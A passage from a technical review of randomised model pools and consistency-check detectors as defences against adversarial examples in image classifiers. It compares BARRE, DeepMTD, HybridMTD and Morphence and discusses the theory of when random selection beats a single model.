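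The theorem depends on the penalty λ. An attack that fools only h₂ succeeds with probability 1 − α and incurs a penalty of λ. Because α is greater than 1 − λ, the penalty exceeds the expected gain, so the attacker does not exploit h₂'s new weaknesses. As λ gets smaller, α has to get closer to 1, and at λ = 0 no mixture satisfies the condition. Standard robustness tests do not penalise perturbations within the budget, so the theorem does not imply better robust accuracy in those tests.

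Pinot and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not randomise. This matters much less, because an attacker who knows the selection probabilities can do as well with the best single perturbation as with any random mixture. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* does not include the penalty, and shows that the best randomised classifier has a risk no higher than that of the best deterministic one, though the two risks may be equal.

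### When a pool of two beats its best member

Dbouk and Shanbhag asked a narrower question in 2023: when does a given pool do better than the best model in it? For two models, let r be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either one but not both at once. An even draw has a risk of

½(η₁ + η₂ − r).

The average of the two risks counts each of these inputs as a certain success. Under random selection the attacker succeeds on them only half the time, which is why the formula subtracts r/2. The even draw beats the more robust model exactly when

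r > |η₁ − η₂|.

If this condition fails, the defender should always use the more robust model. Since r cannot exceed either model's risk, a second model with more than twice the first one's risk can never help. In the example with A and B, r is 40% but the difference between the risks is 60%.

With two models, no uneven split can be the only best choice. The attacker here picks the best perturbation for each image separately, so on an image where he can fool either model but not both, he attacks whichever the defender uses more often. The pool's risk therefore changes linearly as the defender adjusts the probabilities, except for a bend at the even split. Uneven probabilities gave the lowest risk in MTDeep, but its attacker picks one attack and applies it to every image.

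The same reasoning casts doubt on the original results for boosted adversarial training, the defence that Pinot and colleagues built on their theorem. They used the adversarially trained network 80% of the time and reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adaptive PGD, compared with 42% for that network alone. When Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the defence, an attacker who targeted the second network could fool it on almost every image. If that was also true of the original, the pool's accuracy was at most 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 58% = 45%, even if no perturbation fooled both networks. On CIFAR-100 the same calculation gives at most 36%, compared with a reported 40%. In that case, the original attack must have missed perturbations that would have worked. Tests with ARC later confirmed that this happened with the rebuilt versions.

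### Choosing probabilities for larger pools

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that a defender with three models needs to compare only a few options: using one model alone, choosing between two or among all three with equal probability, or giving one model half the probability and the others a quarter each. The last option can be best when two of the models share many weaknesses, because together they offer little more protection than one.

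Larger pools have too many options to list, but every local minimum of the pool's risk is also a global minimum, so the defender can approach the best probabilities in steps. He starts with equal probabilities, attacks the pool on a set of training images, and records how often the perturbations fool each model. He then moves probability away from the models that failed most, and repeats with smaller and smaller adjustments. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that this converges on the best probabilities for those images if the attack always finds the worst perturbation. In practice they use the ARC attack, which isn't guaranteed to do so for neural networks.

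### BARRE

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design BARRE, a training method. The first network undergoes ordinary adversarial training. Each new network starts from the previous network's weights and trains on adversarial examples made against the whole pool, including itself. BARRE updates the selection probabilities at regular intervals during training.

BARRE differs from boosted adversarial training mainly by including the new network in the attack. The training examples therefore also exploit the new network's weaknesses, so it cannot specialise entirely in resisting perturbations that fool the earlier networks. This method is designed to keep each network's risk low while increasing the number of images on which the attacker cannot fool every network at once.

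The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, under ARC with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained the networks in the "independent" pool from different random starts, without encouraging them to differ. MRBoost is a training method for deterministic ensembles, but here the defender draws one of its networks at random.

| Dataset and network | Pool size | One network | Independent pool | MRBoost pool | BARRE pool |
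|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 5 | 42.0 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.2 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.7 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 5 | 17.7 | 19.7 | 21.0 | 21.1 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV1 | 5 | 23.5 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 4 | 24.2 | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 |

BARRE gains 3 to 5 points over a single network. These gains are more credible than those of earlier pools because they were measured with ARC. Most of the improvement comes from random selection among robust networks, since the independent pool already gains 2 to 4 points and BARRE adds at most two more. The gains are still far below the theoretical limit. Five ResNet-20s with a risk of 58% each could in principle have a pool risk of under 12%, but BARRE's pool has a risk of about 53%. Dbouk and Shanbhag take this gap as a sign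 that there is room to improve.

Weak members lowered accuracy in one of the MRBoost pools. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, drawing the four networks equally often gave 24.0% accuracy, slightly below the 24.2% of the first network alone. Choosing better probabilities raised the pool's accuracy to 25.7%. For MobileNetV1 on CIFAR-10, the best probability for the fifth network was zero.

BARRE's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation. With four ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, BARRE and a deterministic MRBoost ensemble both reach about 52% robust accuracy, but BARRE runs only one network per image instead of four. The MRBoost ensemble is more accurate on unaltered images, at 85.1% compared with BARRE's 83.5%.

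### A deterministic classifier that does at least as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues extended the two-model condition to pools of any size. For each input, they compare the total probability of the models that the attacker can fool separately with the total probability of those he can fool together. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins by matching the other's hidden choice. Averaged over the data,

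pool's risk = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap.

A pool beats its best member exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk, so random selection cannot help if the gap is zero.

Their toy example has two labels and four data points. Half the data are at one point with label 1, and a sixth are at each of three points with label 0. The lowest risk a linear classifier can achieve is 1/3, and two different classifiers achieve it. Choosing between those two with equal probability lowers the risk to 1/4. The improvement of 1/12 comes from a single point that the attacker can push across either boundary but not across both at once.

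A deterministic classifier can do better still. Suppose the defender runs both linear classifiers and returns label 1 only if both return it. To make this rule fail on a point with label 0, the attacker must fool both classifiers with the same perturbation, which he can do on at most one of the three points. He cannot fool either classifier on the point with label 1, so the rule's risk is at most 1/6. The rule's boundary has a corner where the two lines meet, so the rule is outside the family of linear classifiers that the pool came from.

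Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that such a rule exists for every randomised classifier with two labels. With a pool of three equally likely models, for example, the defender could run all three instead of drawing one, draw a number k at random from 1, 2 and 3, and return label 1 if at least k models return it. If two models return label 1, both methods return it with probability 2/3, and their probabilities also match in every other case.

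The attacker, however, can choose the best perturbation without knowing k. If the correct label is 0, it is the one that makes the most models return 1, and if the correct label is 1, it is the one that makes the fewest return 1. The pool's risk is therefore the average of the risks of the three fixed rules, so at least one rule has a risk no higher than the pool's. If the models are selected with unequal probabilities, the rules become weighted votes.

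### Why the two theorems are compatible

Pinot and colleagues show that for any deterministic classifier there is a mixture that beats it, while Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that for any mixture there is a deterministic classifier at least as good. Both results can hold because the attackers differ. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot and colleagues penalise the attacker for perturbing inputs, so he may leave a rarely used model alone. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues impose no such penalty.

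Without a penalty, the claim that randomising always helps would be false for two labels. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite proofs that a best deterministic classifier exists when the defender can choose almost any classifier, and their own theorem implies that no mixture can beat it.

A real defender has only a few networks of a certain size, and choosing among them at random may do better than using any one of them, even if a better deterministic classifier exists outside the pool. The weighted vote that would do at least as well requires running every network in the pool, so for two-label problems, random selection is useful mainly because it saves computation. Even a defender with enough computation for a vote should consider other uses for it, because Dbouk and Shanbhag found that one larger adversarially trained network could match a deterministic MRBoost ensemble in both robustness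 and computation required.

### More than two labels

The argument for a deterministic substitute fails with three or more labels. Suppose three equally common images belong to different classes, and the attacker can turn any two of them into the same altered image, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give each shared image one label, so the attacker can make it misclassify at least one image from every pair. It can therefore protect at most one of the three images, and its risk is at least 2/3.

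Now consider two models that resolve these conflicts in opposite ways.

| Shared image | Label from model A | Label from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Between 1 and 3 | 3 | 1 |

The attacker can fool either model on all three images, but no single perturbation fools both. Choosing between them with equal probability therefore gives a risk of 1/2, lower than any deterministic classifier can achieve. This cannot happen with two labels, because two of the three images would share a label and would not conflict.

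Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) study this kind of conflict systematically in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*. For data made up of separate points, they express the defender's problem as set packing, which means choosing as many items as possible with no two that clash. They identify three conditions on the arrangement of the data that must hold for randomising to help, and construct several examples in which it significantly reduces the best achievable risk.

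This result strengthens the theoretical case for random selection, since most image classifiers have more than two labels. However, the examples are constructed, so they do not show how often photographs conflict in this way. The three-image example also requires each pair of images to be within two perturbation budgets of each other, which is hard to satisfy with photographs of different objects when the perturbations are too small to see.

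### How much real networks overlap

The matching penny gap gives a practical measure of overlap. An attacker who could see which model was drawn would tailor the perturbation to that model and succeed at a rate equal to the members' average risk. Dividing the pool's risk by that average gives the share of that success rate the attacker keeps when the draw is secret.

| Pool | How the members differ | Success if the attacker saw the draw | Success with a secret draw | Share kept |
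|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ImageNet networks, attacked by Perdomo and Singer | Architecture | At most 100% | 84% | At least 84% |
| Three DVERGE ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 | Training meant to separate their weaknesses | At most 100% | 85% | At least 85% |
| Five independent ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 | Random starting weights | About 58% | 54% | About 93% |

The last row assumes that the five networks are about equally robust, which is reasonable because Dbouk and Shanbhag trained them the same way. Under the same assumption, the attacker keeps 94% to 95% of his success against the other two independent pools on CIFAR-10 and 97% to 98% against those on CIFAR-100. A stronger attack on the pool would raise these percentages.

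A high share does not always mean that many perturbations fool more than one network. If only one of five networks is vulnerable on a certain image, the attacker loses nothing by targeting that network, so the gap for that image is zero and secrecy does not help the defender. The first two rows are clearer evidence of shared weaknesses, because each perturbation fooled most of the pool on average.

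Transfer rates between pairs of networks often look much more favourable, as they did for the DVERGE pool, but they give only a lower bound on the overlap. A perturbation that transfers fools both networks. When one fails to transfer, a different perturbation might still fool both, since the attacker only tried to fool the first network.

Pairwise tests can still show which kinds of variety help. The MTDeep experiment and the tests by Peng and colleagues suggest that combining different designs helps, but the benefit depends on which designs are used, and a joint attack may remove much of it.

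### Why the weaknesses coincide

The networks probably share weaknesses because they learn from the same images. A network trained for accuracy will use any pattern that helps to predict the label, including patterns too faint or too abstract for a person to notice. Another network trained on the same images is likely to use them too, even if its layers are arranged differently, so a perturbation that alters those patterns can mislead both networks. Qin and colleagues explained the shared weaknesses of their hand-designed library in a similar way.

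Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe an extreme case in which all the models' boundaries are parallel. A perturbation that crosses the farthest boundary within reach then also crosses all the nearer ones, so the matching penny gap is zero and adding more such models cannot help. The boundaries of real networks are not exactly parallel, but the more they face the same way, the closer the pool comes to this case.

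DVERGE is designed to separate these patterns, so it tests the explanation fairly directly. Transfer between pairs of models was low, as the explanation predicts. But the joint attack still succeeded, which suggests that separating the patterns was not enough, perhaps because the perturbation budget lets an attacker disturb several patterns at once.

Making the models' gradients differ is also an incomplete remedy. A gradient describes how a network responds to a tiny change at one point, but the attacker can move the image some distance from that point. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that the theory behind TRS, another method of training varied networks, requires the models to be smooth as well as to have different gradients. If a network's response changes sharply between nearby inputs, differences between gradients at the original image may be a poor guide to the boundaries farther away.

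### What a searched library would need

A searched library would have to contain robust networks as well as varied ones. Devaguptapu and colleagues tested five searched architectures on CIFAR-10. Without adversarial training, the networks kept only 3% to 11% accuracy under PGD, so an attacker who knew which one had been drawn from a pool of all five would succeed about 92% of the time. A single adversarially trained ResNet-20 has a risk of 58%. To match it, keeping the draw secret would have to reduce the attacker's success by more than a third, but secrecy achieved a reduction of at most a sixth for the pools in the table above.

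Defenders also have to measure each member's robustness on their own data, because a network that would weaken a pool for one task might be useful for another. The DARTS network was much less robust than ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but on a dataset of flower photographs it kept 19% accuracy under PGD, while ResNet-18 kept only 11%.

A search program could use Dbouk and Shanbhag's results to screen candidates. The results suggest that a new network's risk should be at most (1 + 1/m) times that of the weakest of the m networks already in the pool. If the weakest of five networks has a risk of 50%, the sixth should have a risk of no more than 60%. From the third network on, this is a rule of thumb. If the second network exceeds the limit, however, the pool cannot do better than the first network alone.

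The program should make its final choice by scoring each set of networks as a whole on its risk under a joint attack. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues recommend developing training methods that increase the matching penny gap directly, but a search that maximised only the gap could choose fragile networks. The gap can be large because the members are fragile in different ways, as in the infinite pool where the attacker could defeat every classifier separately. The pool's total risk depends on both how fragile its members are and how much their weaknesses overlap.

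Pairwise transfer rates would take less compute to use as the search objective, but they give only a lower bound on the overlap. A joint attack that follows the average gradient is also unsuitable, because the search might select networks whose gradients cancel.

The R2S subnetworks, which come from a search over connections, allow an estimate of how often models in a searched pool fail on the same perturbation. A single similar subnetwork has a risk of about 54% under PGD, and AutoAttack succeeded 48% of the time against the pool of six, so the attack on the pool was roughly nine-tenths as successful. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different attacks and different sets of subnetworks. Running ARC on each member separately and then on the whole pool would measure the overlap directly.

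## Can a system that consults one model notice an attack?

When a system consults one randomly drawn model, an attack goes unnoticed whether or not it succeeds. If the perturbation fools the model, the wrong label looks like any other, and if it fails, the system returns the right label with no sign of an attack. Song and colleagues raised this objection to MTDeep in 2019, along with their point about common perturbations.

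The drawn model's confidence is a poor substitute for a second answer, because an attacker can make the model confident in the wrong label, for instance by raising κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The system could get a second answer by drawing again for the same scene. A car's camera captures many frames of a road sign as the car approaches, and if a freshly drawn model classifies each frame, conflicting labels could reveal an attack. But the system would then be consulting several models over time, and would need a rule for comparing their answers.

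### Resisting an attack and detecting it

A system resists an attack if it returns the right label, and detects it if it flags the input as suspect. It can do either without the other. Detection is useful when a person or device can act on the alarm. A driver can look at a road sign the car has flagged, a face-recognition lock can refuse entry and ask for a code, and a manufacturer can learn from its logs that someone is attacking its products. Alarms also help when an attacker can try repeatedly, because a defender who notices the failed attempts may block him before one works.

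A consistency check raises an alarm when several models disagree about an input. The table compares random selection among three equally likely models with a system that runs all three, returns the majority label, and raises an alarm unless they all agree.

| Effect of the perturbation | One model drawn at random | All three, with a consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Fools one model | Wrong one time in three, no alarm | Right label, alarm |
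| Fools two models, which give the same wrong label | Wrong two times in three, no alarm | Wrong label, alarm |
| Fools all three, which do not all give the same label | Always wrong, no alarm | Wrong label, alarm |
| Fools all three, which give the same wrong label | Always wrong, no alarm | Wrong label, no alarm |

In the second and third rows, a person who responds to the alarm can correct the wrong label. To avoid the alarm, the attacker needs a single perturbation that makes all the models give the same wrong label. When there are only two possible labels, any perturbation that fools all the models does this.

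### How DeepMTD works

Song and colleagues built a consistency check into fMTD, a defence for cameras and other small devices. Song, Yan and Tan (2021) renamed it in *DeepMTD* and tested it against better-informed attackers. Song and colleagues assume the attacker has the factory-installed network, called the base model, and its training data. After the sale, each device makes its own variants of the base model, called fork models.

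1. The device copies the base model and adds a random amount to every weight. The amount lies between w times the smallest and w times the largest weight in the same matrix, with w typically 0.1 to 0.3.
2. It retrains the copy on the original data until accuracy on held-out images has stopped improving for five passes, and keeps the best version.
3. It repeats this independently, by default until it has 20 forks.
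4. It runs the forks on each input and raises an alarm if too few of them agree. A threshold T sets the required share. At the default, T = 1, a single dissenting fork triggers the alarm.
5. It takes the most common label as its answer.

Retraining a fork took 11 to 18 passes through the data, while training a network from scratch took 22 to 44. Making 20 forks for traffic signs took about 45 minutes on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer with a graphics processor, so an electric car could do this while charging overnight. The attacker can know the whole procedure, but not the random amounts that a particular device added. Because the attacker also has the base model, Song and colleagues describe the forks as only a "quasi-secret".

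DeepMTD has two modes. In autonomous mode, it always acts on the majority label, so the alarm doesn't affect the answer. In human-in-the-loop mode, a person classifies every flagged input, and the system uses the majority label for the rest.

### What disagreement reveals

The design grew out of an experiment in which Song and colleagues trained new models from scratch instead of forking them. They trained 20 for each of three datasets (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs). They then used the Carlini-Wagner attack at its lowest strength to build 570 adversarial examples against the base model, and gave these to the new models.

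The 20 models disagreed on 51% of the examples and all gave the same label for the other 49%. That shared label was correct 99.5% of the time, so all 20 models returned the same wrong label for only about one in 400 of all the examples.

A system that drew one of the 20 models at random would flag none of these examples and misclassify roughly 7% to 17% of them, the transfer rates that Song and colleagues measured for single new models. The consistency check flagged half of the examples, and nearly all of those it missed were harmless. But it doesn't log those failed attacks, so it undercounts attempted attacks.

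In pools of forks rather than independently trained models, the detection rate rose from about 50% with three forks to about 90% with 20. At w = 0.3, 20 forks flagged 90% of the altered digits, 84% of the photographs and all of the traffic signs. These rates may exceed 51% partly because a fork resembles the base model, so an example built for the base model is more likely to fool some of the forks. A high detection rate can therefore come from a more vulnerable pool, so the share of attacks that still end in a wrong answer is a better measure.

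By that measure, the forks' majority vote defeated 98% of the attacks on photographs at w = 0.3 and on traffic signs at w = 0.5. It did worse on digits, where the same attack setting produced larger perturbations. Models trained from scratch defeated nearly all the attacks on digits but required up to four times as much training.

The alarm's benefit is clearest in a test on sign-language letters, for which Song and colleagues built 552 adversarial examples from images of 24 hand shapes. The majority vote of 20 forks labelled 81.3% of them correctly. When a person classified the flagged images, accuracy rose to 100%, so the alarm had flagged every image the vote got wrong.

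### False alarms

Accurate models also disagree about unaltered images. With 20 forks and T = 1, the alarm went off for fewer than 2% of digits and a few per cent of traffic signs, but for more than 20% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Lowering T to 0.6 reduced the rate for photographs to between 5% and 10%. Adding forks or making them more different from one another raised the rate.

Some of these alarms are useful. In their 2019 preprint, Song and colleagues found that the majority label was right for only about 60% of the unaltered images that set off the alarm, and for nearly all of those that did not. Disagreement among the models indicates that an image is hard to classify, whatever the cause. Sending such images to a person improved accuracy even when there was no attack, from about 97% to nearly 100% on traffic signs. That result assumes the person never makes a mistake, which is reasonable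 when perturbations are faint but less so when a driver has only a second to look.

On traffic signs, the system detected nearly 100% of attacks built on the base model, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. A person would therefore have to check one unaltered sign in 25. If one sign in 10,000 carried an attack, 10,000 signs would produce about 400 false alarms and one real one. A driver would soon learn to ignore the alarm, but a system that quietly slowed the car or took another photograph could tolerate that many false alarms.

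Better classifiers should give fewer false alarms. The CIFAR-10 base model was right only about 80% of the time. Song and colleagues advise starting from a model with high ordinary accuracy. The three DARTS networks that Shu and colleagues trained were much more accurate, and any two of them disagreed on about 2.1% of unaltered images. Whenever the three are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs disagree, so a check that ran all three networks would flag at most about 3% of unaltered images.

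### Stopping early

Running all 20 forks takes 20 times the computation of running one. Running them in parallel on the Xavier saved little time, because they competed for the same processor. Song and colleagues therefore ran them one after another. The system first draws three forks at random and treats the input as clean if their agreement meets the threshold. Otherwise it adds one fork at a time until the agreement meets the threshold, and raises the alarm if it has used all 20 without reaching it.

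In the 2021 tests on traffic signs, the system used an average of 4.1 forks for an unaltered image and 13.4 for an adversarial one when it required all of them to agree. A 50% threshold reduced these averages to 3.0 and 3.3, but an image then passes as clean when only two of three forks agree.

When the system requires unanimity, the first three forks determine the outcome. If they agree, the system stops, and if they disagree, no later answer can restore unanimity, so it always runs the other 17 and raises the alarm. An average of 13.4 forks means that the first three disagreed on about 61% of the adversarial examples. In human-in-the-loop mode, running the last 17 is unnecessary because the person will supply the answer.

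Checking three forks misses more attacks than checking 20, but many of the extra misses are harmless because all three forks classify the input correctly. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, early stopping lowered the share of attacks defeated by only 2.2%, though the test used just 90 adversarial examples.

Early stopping also lets an attacker make the system do more work. On the Jetson Nano, a less powerful board, the average time per image rose from 3.5 milliseconds when every image was clean to 10.9 when every image was adversarial. Even without changing the final label, an attacker could slow the system down or overwhelm the person who answers the alarms. Random selection takes the same amount of work for every input.

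### Attackers who build their own forks

All the attacks so far targeted the base model alone. In 2021, Song and colleagues tested an attacker who follows the DeepMTD procedure himself. He makes 20 forks and searches for a perturbed image x' that minimises

D(x, x') + c · Σₖ Lₖ(x'),

where D measures the size of the perturbation and Lₖ is the Carlini-Wagner loss on his fork k. Against the attacker's own 20 forks, the success rate was 50% to 57%. The same figure describes the danger to a deterministic ensemble that the attacker has already obtained.

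The examples also transferred well, fooling a single new model 38% to 52% of the time, compared with 7% to 17% for examples built on the base model. They were then tested on 20 forks the attacker had never seen, made with w = 0.3. The last three columns show how many of each dataset's 100 examples had each outcome, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Dataset | Success on attacker's own forks | Success on a new model | Flagged | Missed, right label | Missed, wrong label |
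|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 50% | 38% | 87 | 11 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 52% | 91 | 6 | 3 |
| Traffic signs | 52% | 51% | 94 | 1 | 5 |

Detection remained high, but missed attacks were no longer almost always harmless. On traffic signs, the defence gave the right label for only one of the six missed attacks (16.7%). Six examples are too few for a reliable percentage, but in the other five, 20 unseen forks agreed on a wrong label. When Song and colleagues lowered T to reduce false alarms on signs to about 2%, the defence defeated 72% of these attacks, compared with 98.9% of attacks built on the base model. Using models trained from scratch raised the 72% to 99%, with 4% false alarms.

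These tests probably understate what such an attacker could do. The attack was designed to change the majority vote with the smallest possible perturbation, and in the three examples that Song and colleagues show, it fooled 55% to 65% of the forks. A narrow majority is enough to change the vote, but a nearly even split is also the easiest result for a consistency check to catch. An attacker who knew about the check would accept a larger perturbation to make all the forks agree.

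Song and colleagues also tried a universal perturbation, like those in MTDeep's ImageNet tests. They built it on a traffic-sign model, and it fooled that model 38% of the time and a new one 37%, so switching models gave almost no protection. In human-in-the-loop mode, DeepMTD reduced the error rate to 16% with 5% false alarms, and to 5% with 11% false alarms. This protection came from detecting the attack, which a system that picks one model at random cannot do.

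### HybridMTD: several answers but no alarm

*HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) combines random selection with a vote. It trains ten networks of different designs for each task, draws four of them for each input, and returns the most common label, choosing at random if two labels tie. The paper doesn't describe a way to detect attacks, although the system could flag a possible attack by comparing the four answers, without running any more models.

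Suppose a perturbation makes four of the ten networks return the same wrong label and leaves the others correct. One network drawn at random is wrong 40% of the time. A vote among four randomly drawn networks is wrong 33% of the time, counting half of the ties as errors. The four drawn networks disagree 92% of the time, so flagging every disagreement would catch most of these attacks. If the perturbation fools eight of the ten, one network is wrong 80% of the time and the vote 93% of the time, but 67% of draws are still flagged. Compared with using one network, voting reduces errors under a weak attack and increases them under a strong one, while flagging disagreements is useful against both.

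Tahayori and colleagues tested seven attacks on handwritten digits, Twitter messages, network connection records and heart signals. Four of the attacks use the models' gradients to perturb the input: FGSM, its iterated version BIM, JSMA (which changes the most influential features) and Carlini-Wagner. A fifth builds adversarial examples on four substitute networks. The other two poison the training of four of the ten networks, which is a different problem from adversarial examples.

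| Data and attack | One fixed network | One network drawn at random | HybridMTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, JSMA | 0.3% | 74.6% | 94.9% |
| Digits, Carlini-Wagner | 78.9% | 78.2% | 85.0% |
| Twitter messages, BIM | 15.2% | 20.4% | 21.0% |
| Heart signals, Carlini-Wagner | 52.1% | 50.5% | 68.2% |
| Network records, substitute networks | 19.6% | 43.1% | 99.8% |

The gradient attacks are called white-box because the attacker knows all ten networks, but the attacker builds each example against only four of them. Tahayori and colleagues leave attacks on more of the pool to future work and consider that level of access unrealistic. The tests therefore omit the attack most likely to defeat the system. Some attacks were also too weak to be informative. Under BIM, for instance, the single undefended digit network kept 98.0% accuracy.

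The figures in the last row of the table cannot all come from one pool tested on one set of examples. If an evenly drawn network is right 43% of the time, then on average 4.3 of the ten networks are right about each record. A vote can be right only if at least one of the four drawn networks is right. With that average, this happens at most 94% of the time, but the table gives 99.8% for the vote. The two tests may have used different draws or different examples. The paper also reports the same accuracy on unaltered data, to two decimal places, for one network and for the vote on all four datasets. Its comparisons between random selection and voting are therefore weak evidence.

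The costs of these schemes differ mainly in how many models they run on each input.

| Scheme | Unaltered input | Adversarial input | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1 | 1 | No |
| HybridMTD | 4 | 4 | No |
| DeepMTD, early stopping, unanimity required | 4.1 | 13.4 | Yes |
| DeepMTD, all forks | 20 | 20 | Yes |

A defender could also consult a second model only for a random sample of inputs, or only where a mistake would be costly. Suppose a perturbation makes half of a pool of 20 return the same wrong label. Two models drawn at random from the pool disagree 53% of the time, and three disagree 79% of the time. Much of the benefit of a consistency check therefore comes from the first one or two additional models, unless the attack has fooled nearly the whole pool.

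### When the models agree on the wrong label

An attacker who has the models can make agreement part of his objective. He chooses a wrong label t and looks for the perturbation within the budget that maximises

minᵢ [Zᵢ(x + δ)ₜ − max over j ≠ t of Zᵢ(x + δ)ⱼ],

where Zᵢ gives the logits of model i. The bracket is the margin by which t leads on that model, so the formula is the smallest margin in the pool. If it is above zero, every model returns t and a consistency check sees nothing wrong. The attacker can try each wrong label in turn. This is harder than making every model err, and the budget may not allow it. But the two aims are related, and Perdomo and Singer's joint attack already fooled all five of their networks on 64 of 100 photographs.

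Other kinds of detector have failed against attackers who took them into account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker was unaware of them. When the attacker knew the detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

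One of the ten was a second network trained to distinguish unaltered images from adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, it detected 98% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples. To defeat it, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra "adversarial" class, which scored highest whenever the detector would flag the image. They then ran their usual attack on this function, targeting a wrong label other than "adversarial". The attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10, the increase was under 5%.

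Eight of the ten detectors relied on a second network or a statistical test, so their failure does not prove that comparing separate models must also fail. But the same method of attack applies directly to a pool with a consistency check, because such a pool is also a classifier with one additional answer. The attacker needs either the models themselves or substitutes similar enough that adversarial examples made on them transfer to the pool.

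There is also a theoretical reason to doubt claims of near-perfect detection. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector robust to perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2. Given a possibly altered input x', the new classifier searches every point within ε/2 of x' for one that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label.

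If the attacker moved the original image x by no more than ε/2, the search can always find a point the detector accepts, because x itself is one. Any other point it finds is within ε/2 of x' and therefore within ε of x. By assumption, the detector rejects every wrongly classified point in that range, so an accepted point must have the right label. The search would take far too long to run, but in principle it turns a detector that is robust within ε into a classifier that is robust within ε/2.

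Tramèr uses the result to check published claims about 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results would imply a classifier far more robust than any known. The same reasoning applies to a fixed pool with a consistency check. A claim that such a pool catches every attack within 8/255, even by attackers who have the models, would imply a comparably robust classifier at 4/255. DeepMTD's results do not conflict with Tramèr's because DeepMTD makes a weaker claim, which assumes that attackers never have the forks they are attacking.

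### Watching the sequence of queries

A defender can also look for attacks without comparing models. An attacker who sees only the outputs usually has to submit many slightly different versions of an image to find one that works. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes keeping earlier queries and flagging new ones that resemble too many of them. Using a neural network trained to measure similarity, this method easily detected the best attacks of the time. This kind of detector examines only the inputs, so it would work with random selection and needs no second classifier. Rajagopal and Nirmala included a sequence detector in their untested Dynamic Neural Defense.

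*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) applies the idea to attacks that make a model perform a different task. Its detector begins checking once it has stored k queries. When it finds a suspicious group, it records a detection and clears the store, so it can record at most one detection for every k + 1 queries. The test treats all the attacker's queries as coming from one user. An attacker who used many accounts would be harder to track if the defender kept a separate record for each.

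The similarity threshold involves the same compromise as T in DeepMTD. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), detectors that rely only on similarity need a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, and attackers can exploit this by probing the system and making their queries just different enough to avoid detection. The 2019 work already described query blinding, a general strategy for evading such detectors.

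The 2026 paper adds a second signal, how the classifier's probabilities change over a series of queries, which allows a looser similarity threshold. On mixtures of ordinary and malicious queries, it reports detecting all attack sequences with 6% false alarms, compared with 97% and 42% for other leading detectors. Random selection might interfere with this signal, because the probabilities would also change whenever the system drew a different model. The defender could avoid this by also running one fixed model on every query, used only for detection, but that would double the number of models run.

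Monitoring queries does nothing against an attacker who prepares the perturbation on his own copies of the models and submits it once. It also suits a website that classifies uploaded images, where an honest user rarely submits the same picture a hundred times, better than a car, whose camera routinely produces long runs of nearly identical frames.

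## Does hiding or replacing the pool help?

A joint attack such as ARC needs the weights of the models it targets. A defender can try to withhold them by keeping the pool secret, replacing it before anyone can study it, or making new models for every input. These measures are meant to hide the pool's members, whereas plain random selection hides only which member of a known pool will classify an input. Each measure works only if its assumptions about the attacker hold.

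| Defence | If someone steals the models | What an attacker can learn from queries | What must hold for models trained on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret pool | The pool is exposed until the defender trains a new one | Enough to train substitutes, if he sends enough queries | They fail on different perturbations from the pool |
| Pool that expires | The theft is useful until the pool expires | As much as he can collect before the pool expires | New pools fail on different perturbations from old ones |
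| Pool regenerated for every input | The stolen models are out of date at once, but a stolen generator is not | How the generated models behave on average | Generated models fail on different perturbations from one another |

A fixed secret pool is hard to replace because the defender must train new networks, a step the other two designs automate. None of the three designs stops an attacker from training his own models, as the attacker in DeepMTD did when he built forks. Their value therefore depends on how well adversarial examples made on his models transfer to the defender's.

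### Morphence, a pool that expires

*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) describes a system that makes each pool from one accurate base model and retires the whole pool after a fixed number of queries.

1. It copies the base model n times and adds random noise to the weights of each copy.
2. It retrains each copy on a different version of the training images, for example rotated or shifted. If a copy remains much less accurate than the base model, it starts again with less noise.
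3. It also trains p of the n copies on adversarial examples.
4. For each input, it runs all n models and returns the label from the most confident one.
5. After Q queries, it switches to a new pool that it has prepared in advance.

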